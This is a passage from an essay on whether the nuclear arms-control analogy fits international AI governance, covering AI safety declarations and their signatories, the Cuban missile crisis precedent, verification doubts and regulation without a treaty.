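Besides the technical objections, the nuclear comparison faces the political objection that governments agreed nuclear war would be a catastrophe but do not agree about AI. Events in Shenzhen support this objection. On the day Trump and Xi met, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The American and Chinese leaders apparently also reached an understanding that day about AI in military decisions, but the only account of it is Bessent's.

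Governments have, however, agreed in writing that AI could be dangerous. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 recognises "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its signatories included the United States and China, according to Belga's *US, China and EU sign statement on risks of artificial intelligence*. Six months later in Seoul, a group of states signed a statement warning that frontier AI might help non-state groups make or use chemical and biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists those states. A broader statement followed in Paris in 2025, and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published its signatories.

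| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

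A government may refuse to sign a statement because it is too weak or because it is too strong. The Standard quotes a British spokesperson who said that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. Britain therefore stayed out partly because it found the text too weak. All six governments have acknowledged serious risks at least once, but the Bletchley Declaration called on them only to understand and manage those risks together, and did not require any of them to give up a planned training run.

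The nuclear consensus was also less complete than the objection implies. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, five years before the Cuban missile crisis, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals. China and France refused to sign the partial test ban of 1963 and joined the NPT only in 1992. Agreement between the two leading powers and some other countries was enough to start.

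Fear did speed up that agreement. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders' messages took hours to get through. They agreed on a hotline eight months later and on the partial test ban two months after that. But they could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty. They did not accept regular inspections of their own missile bases until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 25 years after the crisis.

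AI diplomacy has followed the first part of that pattern, but faster. Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. By then Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent.

These events differ from the Cuban missile crisis in ways that make binding limits harder to reach. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president himself put the chance of war between one in three and even. The starkest warnings about AI come from researchers and company heads, while the American president thinks the technology is almost completely good. The 2026 break-ins are not known to have killed anyone, and governments could treat them as failures by particular companies.

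Leaders also have more hope of winning an AI race than they had of winning a nuclear war. By 1962, neither superpower could expect to fight a nuclear war without terrible losses. Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". McGuire thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe that it can catch up. As long as both governments expect to gain from winning, each has reason to warn the other about accidents but little reason to stop developing AI.

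The objection is therefore a strong one against a treaty like the MIRI draft, but it barely applies to a hotline or shared testing methods. A worse accident might change this, especially one that harmed both countries. But governments might blame each other for it, and under the MIRI team's assumptions the first truly serious accident could cause human extinction.

### A Russian analyst's doubt

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely even if governments want one. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban is "practically impossible" in technical terms. His view is not a statement of the Russian government's position.

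Kozyulin points to the secrecy of advanced research, the large number of users, and the speed with which AI spreads into other products, many of them with both civilian and military uses. He also thinks much depends on the Pentagon, which understands how hard AI is to control. His reasons are strongest for models already in circulation and weaker against an agency that checks only the largest training runs. But Russian officials who shared his view would have little reason to open their own sites, since they would expect other countries to cheat undetected.

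### Acting without an agreement

Some critics of the September call would not wait for governments to agree. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He thinks society is losing control of the companies, not the technology. In his view, the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking, make developers liable, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Aguirre likewise wants every country to license AI developers and keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market.

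Such measures would need no treaty, and the EU's market is large enough for most American developers to care about. They would work well against carelessness like that which led to this year's break-ins, but would do much less about a secret government project or a developer that sells nothing abroad. This is because a European regulator has no right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.
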